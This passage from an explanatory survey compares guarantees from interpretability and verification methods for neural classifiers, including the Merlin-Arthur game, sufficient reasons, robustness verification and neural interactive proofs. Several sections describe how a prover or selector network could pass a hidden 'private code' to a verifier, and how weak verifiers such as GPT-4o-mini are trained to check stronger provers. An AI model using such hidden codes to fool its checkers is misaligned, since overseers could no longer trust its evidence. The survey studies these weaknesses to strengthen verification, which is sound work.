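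Turan and colleagues found that DCR performed poorly. Besides its 52% on CIFAR-100, it scored 38.6% on COCOLogic, about half of NCV's score there. They gave up on ImageNet because a single pass through the data would have taken more than three days. They tried 36 combinations of settings per dataset, so a careless choice of learning rate doesn't explain the poor scores.

But DCR had another handicap besides having to learn the similarities from scratch. To obtain truth values, Turan and colleagues added 1 to each CLIP similarity and halved the result. With the invented similarities for the picture of a biker, "handlebars" would be 0.64 true and "kitchen" would be 0.56 true. Logical rules are not much use when every concept is slightly more true than false. CLIP's similarities are known to cover a narrow range, which is why Tapli and colleagues used a different model for some experiments.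 The test would have been fairer if Turan and colleagues had stretched the similarities to fill the range from 0 to 1.

DCR also isn't the strongest readable competitor when there are many concepts. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) tested DCR and a related model on bird photographs and on CIFAR-10, with more than 100 concepts each, and found error rates close to 100%. They attribute this to rules that join concepts with "and", because one wrong concept invalidates the whole rule. If each concept is right 99% of the time, a rule with 10 concepts has all of them right 90% of the time, but a rule with 100 concepts only 37%.

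Their own model learns between one and five formulas, and a selector network chooses which one to apply to each picture. The formulas can be linear or use operations the user has approved. These models often matched or beat neural networks that used the same concepts. In one task, predicting the horizontal position of a pendulum from a picture, the model found the formula 8 sin θ + 10, which has 6 parts, while the neural networks with the same average error had 706.

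The verifier can also take a simpler form, such as a neural additive model, one of the exceptions in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*. A small network gives each concept its own score, and the model adds up the scores, so a person can draw each concept's effect as a curve. But this model can't solve XOR from shape and colour, because the two coloured shapes in one class still have the same combined score as the two in the other.

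De Santis and colleagues' model uses readable formulas, but they acknowledge that the selector that chooses between them is a black box. The selector sees the whole picture, so it could recognise the class and then pick a formula that gives that answer. That would be a private code like the one Merlin and Arthur can learn without Morgana. A choice between five formulas conveys at most 2.3 bits, which is too little to identify one of 200 bird species but more than enough to answer a question with two possible answers. DCR has a similar problem, because the networks that generate its rules receive more information than the truth values in the finished rule. Neither model has a hostile player to test whether the choice of rule is honest.

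### What the user doesn't see

"Interpretable" has two meanings here, which *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) names separately. A model has *representation interpretability* if its predictions use only information that people can understand, such as named concepts. It has *functional interpretability* if people can also understand the rule that produces a prediction from this information. A neural network that takes concepts as input has only representation interpretability.

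This describes NCV well. The user knows that Arthur used only 32 particular concepts, although this means less if a concept's number also carries other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The user doesn't know how Arthur combined them in his network, which has about 5 million weights on CIFAR-100. Merlin's network is also a black box, so the user can't tell why he chose those 32 concepts.

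Suppose the classes follow an XOR rule, and Arthur sees "orange" and "square" and answers "class one". A reader might conclude that orange things belong to class one, or that squares do, and both conclusions would be wrong. In a linear layer, orange counts for or against a class by the same amount in every picture, but in a neural network it can count for the class when it appears with "square" and against it when it appears with "circle". The list of concepts doesn't show this rule, so the reader has to guess it, and if the list looks plausible, they may guess wrongly without noticing.

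There is still a good case for NCV's kind of interpretability, because insisting on a readable rule can push the difficult part of the decision somewhere less visible. Debot and Marra make this point about models that supplement the concepts with an extra, unlabelled channel. If the task is XOR and the final layer is linear, the model has to use the extra channel to be accurate, even though the two concepts would be sufficient. Arthur doesn't need such a channel. Morgana also tests how his rule behaves, even though nobody can read it. If she rarely succeeds, few of the combinations she can find in ordinary pictures lead him to a wrong class.

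The short input also makes Arthur easier to examine than a network that reads a whole photograph. Four concepts can be shown or hidden in only 16 ways, so one could list Arthur's output for every combination in each picture. The list would show whether "orange" affects the output alone or only together with "square". With 32 concepts, it would need about 4 billion entries. Arthur would first have to be trained on smaller selections, since training normally uses a fixed number of concepts and the outputs might be unreliable with fewer.

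NCV therefore seems interpretable in the evidence it uses but not in its reasoning. The game doesn't require this compromise, because Arthur can be any classifier that works on concepts. Turan and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that purely linear players consistently did worse, but they give no figures. They don't report a game in which Arthur uses a few linear formulas. If the selector that chooses the formula saw only the concepts a prover had shown Arthur, Morgana would also be testing that choice.

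## Do other methods give stronger guarantees for neural classifiers?

The Merlin-Arthur bound applies to an average over pictures and depends on κ and α, which nobody can measure for photographs. Other methods can prove statements about a single picture without such unknowns. They differ in what they prove, which networks they can handle and how large the input can be.

### Parts of a picture that fix the answer

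A *sufficient reason* is a part of the input that fixes the network's answer regardless of what the rest contains. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish three versions, which differ in what may replace the rest:

- For a *baseline* sufficient reason, the answer has to stay the same when one fixed filling, such as black, replaces the other pixels.
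- For a *probabilistic* one, it has to stay the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ when random values replace them.
- For a *robust* one, it has to stay the same for every filling within a permitted range.

If the permitted range includes every possible picture, a robust sufficient reason guarantees that the network gives the same answer for every picture containing the feature. The feature's precision is therefore exactly 1 if we use the network's own answers as the classes. This requires neither κ nor α. It would suit the proposed audit of a hiring classifier, where the company's past decisions serve as the classes.

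An exact explanation gives us less information about the true classes. Suppose a network applies the rule "class A if there is a fish, otherwise class B" to the fish and fruit pictures. Any single fish guarantees that the network answers A, but half of the pictures with that fish belong to class B. Even with an exact explanation, we would therefore still need a limit on κ to infer much about the true class from the network's accuracy.

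Finding small sufficient reasons is also very hard. A program has to search through possible sets of pixels and, for the robust version, check that no filling changes the answer. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest baseline set is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The probabilistic and robust versions are probably harder. Even if a program could instantly check whether a given set is robustly sufficient, finding the smallest one would be NP-hard.

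Approximating the smallest set is also hard. For a picture with n pixels and any t > 0, it is NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic set that is always within a factor of n^(1 − t) of the smallest. The whole picture is already within a factor of n, so in the worst case an efficient method can hardly do better than showing all of it. For robust sets, the corresponding factor is n^(1/2 − t). Like Wäldchen's hardness result, these theorems don't exclude methods that work well on typical networks. But according to Bassan and colleagues, researchers have mostly computed robust sufficient reasons for simple models such as decision trees, or for small neural networks.

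### Networks that select their own sufficient reasons

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient reason together with its answer:

1. The network reads the picture and outputs a class and a score between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. The pixels with a score of at least 0.5 form the explanation.
3. The training procedure changes the other pixels and runs the network again.
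4. The network's loss increases if the first answer is wrong, if the second answer differs from the first, or if the scores are large.

For robust explanations, step 3 is an attack that adjusts each of the other pixels by at most 0.12 in the direction most likely to change the answer. The results below come from test pictures under the same kind of attack.

| Dataset | Network | Share of the picture in the explanation | Answer survives the attack | Change in accuracy (points) |
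|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Simple feed-forward network | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

This method works with a larger network than Pixel-MAC's Arthur and takes a tiny fraction of a second per picture. Methods that search for an explanation after training took 2 to 4.5 minutes per ImageNet picture.

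But the percentages were measured with an attack, so they don't prove anything about fillings the attack didn't try. When it fails to change the answer, another filling might still succeed, just as a stronger Morgana might fool an Arthur who withstood a weak one. The results suggest that the attack was weak. Bassan and colleagues also used it on ordinary networks, with explanations from a search method called SIS. On ImageNet, the attack could change 99.85% of the picture, yet the answer stayed the same 77% of the time. Much smaller changes are usually enough to change an ordinary network's answer.

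The small explanations are also less impressive than they look, because the attack leaves most of the picture recognizable. If a network gave the same answer for every permitted change to the whole picture, the empty set of pixels would be a robust sufficient reason. An explanation with 0.46% of the pixels therefore doesn't show that those pixels identify the object. On MNIST, the robust explanations contained about 11 of the 784 pixels. When Bassan and colleagues instead trained a network for explanations in which black replaced all the other pixels, its explanations contained about 186 pixels.

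However, about 5 pixels were enough to preserve 99% of the answers when random values replaced the other pixels. This is surprising because Arthur often couldn't identify digits from a few pixels once Morgana had broken his private code. The network that selects the 5 pixels also interprets them, so a private code would explain the result. One could test this by letting a hostile selector choose 5 other pixels from the same picture.

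### Proving that small changes don't matter

Robustness verification checks whether a network gives the same answer for every picture close to a given one. "Close" usually means that each pixel's brightness differs by no more than a fixed amount, such as 2 of the 255 steps between black and white. A verification tool tries either to prove that the answer never changes or to find a *counterexample*, a close picture that gets a different answer. If the tool runs out of time, the question remains open.

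The best tools calculate limits on what each layer can output. Suppose the score for "boat" minus the score for "island" is 2a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two hidden units. If a is always between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is at least 0.5, so the network always answers "boat".

If b could be as high as 1, the lower limit would be −0.2, which proves nothing. Both units depend on the same pixels, though, so a might never be at its lowest when b is at its highest. The tool can then split the problem into cases, such as "this ReLU outputs 0" and "this ReLU outputs a positive number", and calculate tighter limits for each. The number of cases can double with every split, which is why large networks are difficult.

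*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But almost a third of the problems concerned small sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs, so this success rate is weak evidence of how well the tool would do on photographs.

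The largest image classifier was VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes its 18 problems, which range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. α,β-CROWN must have settled at least one of these problems, because it scored 2,344 in total. There were 24 sets of problems worth at most 100 points each, so a zero on any set would have limited its total to 2,300. We can't tell from the score whether it proved robustness to changes in the whole picture or only settled easier cases.

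Full test sets give a better idea of what the tools can prove. For one set of problems, Kaulen trained networks to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the six networks.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
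| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

For CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, the standard network has more proofs of robustness than the wide one, but the wide network may still be more robust. If all the undecided pictures turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Accuracy is also much lower when the proofs cover larger changes, with only 57% of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly at 8/255.

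The tools can handle only very small versions of modern image transformers. The competition's two examples, which their designers deliberately kept small, have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. CLIP is much larger, so a proof covering all of NCV, from the pixels to Arthur's answer, is not yet feasible.

Users also have to trust the verification tool. Running the network on a counterexample is an easy way to check it, but the competition has no comparable check for a claim that none exists. The results list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool claims that no counterexample exists. The tool would then act as a prover, and users would not need to trust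 it.

### Robust answers and informative evidence

Robustness verification doesn't show what a classifier's answer is based on. A network that recognizes horses by a source tag could pass easily, because the tag stays readable when every pixel becomes slightly brighter. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't show the user that the network relies on the tag.

Verification tools could still help check the game. On the rendered scenes, NCV's Morgana selects 12 of 64 concept entries. For a given picture, the masks with 64 values between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 12 include all her options and some she cannot choose. If a tool proved that no such mask makes Arthur name a wrong class, then no Morgana could fool him on that picture.

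The competition's new format for describing problems can express a limit on a sum like this one. An input of 64 numbers is small by the competition's standards, but the tool would need to support every operation in Arthur's network. The share of pictures with such a proof would be a lower bound on soundness against a perfect Morgana. This bound would address α but not κ. If a tool failed to find a proof, the only reason might be that the impossible masks, with partly visible entries, fooled Arthur.

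### Proofs that an individual answer is correct

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues) introduced self-proving models, which come closer to an interactive proof in the original sense. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes the approach as training a prover to demonstrate to a fixed verifier that its outputs are correct. The verifier is hand-written rather than learned, so people can analyse it mathematically before using it.

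Suppose a model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can support the claim with the equation 53 = 212 − 159. The verifier checks that the equation is true and that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of the two numbers also divides their difference, which is 53, so it can't be larger than 53. The proof is valid for this pair of numbers no matter how the model found it, and no valid proof exists for a wrong answer.

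This guarantee is much stronger than an average precision, but it needs a verifier that can recognize a correct proof. Nobody knows how to write a short program that checks whether a photograph shows a boat, and such a program would make the classifier mostly unnecessary. Most image classes have no exact definition, which is why learned verifiers such as Arthur are useful and why nobody can prove that their individual answers are correct.

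### Verifiers that ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier too, but let it question the prover over several rounds. The verifier is a weaker network that couldn't solve the problem alone. In their basic version, the verifier's loss is its worst error rate on any true claim plus its worst error rate on any false claim. The prover tries to reduce the error rate on true claims and increase it on false ones.

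They prove that the players form a valid proof system if and only if they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. A proof system is valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. For example, a verifier that accepts every true claim at least 60% of the time and every false claim at most 50% of the time would qualify. This standard is low, but it applies to every input and every prover strategy, whereas the error rates in the Merlin-Arthur theorem are averages over pictures.

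We can't measure the worst error over all possible inputs with a test set, and nothing guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium. The Merlin-Arthur theorem doesn't require an equilibrium, but we have to assume values for κ and α to apply it.

Asking questions can help a weak verifier considerably. In theory, with ideal players, a verifier that can ask questions over many rounds can check all problems in the class PSPACE. PSPACE is believed to be far larger than MA, the class of problems a verifier can check with a single message from Merlin. Hammond and Adam-Day tested the practical benefit on 10,000 random graphs with about ten dots each. The verifier had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the names of their dots, and its network was too simple to tell all the graphs apart without help.

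The verifier learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly when it could question one prover over several rounds. The other versions tested, including debate and the single-message game of Anil and colleagues, brought no improvement. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this largely to the task's simple solution, in which the verifier picks a random dot in one graph and asks the prover for a matching dot in the other. This strategy is impossible if only the prover may send messages, and it is harder to learn with two provers.

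Their second experiment was closer to practical use. For each programming problem, they took two correct solutions written by people and had GPT-4o-mini add a subtle bug to one of them. Half of the bugs changed no more than about seven characters. GPT-4o served as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini served as the verifier, which decided whether a program was correct. After eight rounds of training, the versions in which the verifier questioned one or two provers over several rounds improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

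Part of this gain probably came from a badly trained baseline. The lone verifier rejected too many programs, and training made this worse because it used only the cases that the verifier had judged correctly. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's judgements with the correct ones during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other versions changed little. Questioning must therefore have had a smaller advantage after this change.

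Hammond and Adam-Day estimated worst-case performance by running each test problem ten times and counting the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. The version with two provers did best at first. The improved training reduced this count for every version, with a particularly good result for debate. The count is more informative than average accuracy, but it can't show how the verifier would do on the worst possible program. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods don't yet guarantee safety. They note that Kirchner and colleagues' language-model experiments used only the single-message design, though the verifier's resistance to attacks increased during training.

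### The Merlin-Arthur game with text

The Merlin-Arthur game could also be played with documents, using a language model that retrieves passages and then answers a question from them. Merlin would select passages that support the correct answer, and Morgana would select passages from the same documents that lead Arthur, the model, to a wrong one. This would test whether a poor selection of genuine passages can mislead the model, which is a realistic problem for such systems.

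The theorem needs classes, so it would carry over most easily to questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". An open-ended question can have a correct answer with many wordings, so someone would first have to decide which wordings count as the same class. κ would also remain a problem, because a document of 2,000 words has about 2 million runs of consecutive words, and the proven upper limit on κ is about that large. If Merlin could select only one whole paragraph, the limit would fall to the number of paragraphs in the longest document.

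### What each method guarantees

None of the alternatives replaces the Merlin-Arthur bound, because none proves that the selected evidence is informative about the true class of a photograph. Exact sufficient reasons and robustness proofs are stronger in that they hold for individual pictures, but they describe the network's behaviour, not the picture's true class. Self-proving models can guarantee that an answer is true, but only for problems where people can write the checker.

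| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Models | Largest example described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robust sufficient reasons | The selected part fixes the network's answer for every permitted filling | The permitted range is relevant, and the tool is correct | Simple models and small neural networks | Small neural networks |
| Trained sufficient reasons (Bassan and colleagues) | No proof, only a measured rate of surviving an attack | The attack is strong enough | Neural networks that output a class and an explanation | ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 |
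| Robustness verification | The answer stays the same for every small change to one picture | The permitted changes are relevant, and the tool is correct | Networks whose operations the tool supports | VGG-16 with 150,528 inputs, with at least one problem settled |
| Self-proving models | An answer that passes the check is correct, up to the verifier's soundness error | A sound, hand-written verifier exists | Trained prover with a fixed verifier | Not an image method |
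| Neural interactive proofs | Limits on the error for every input at an equilibrium | Training reaches the equilibrium | Trained provers and verifiers | Short programs, checked by GPT-4o-mini |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | A lower bound on the average precision of the selected features | κ is small, α is not, and the test data are representative | Any classifier that can work from a selection and abstain | ImageNet photographs, but researchers calculated the bound only for MNIST |
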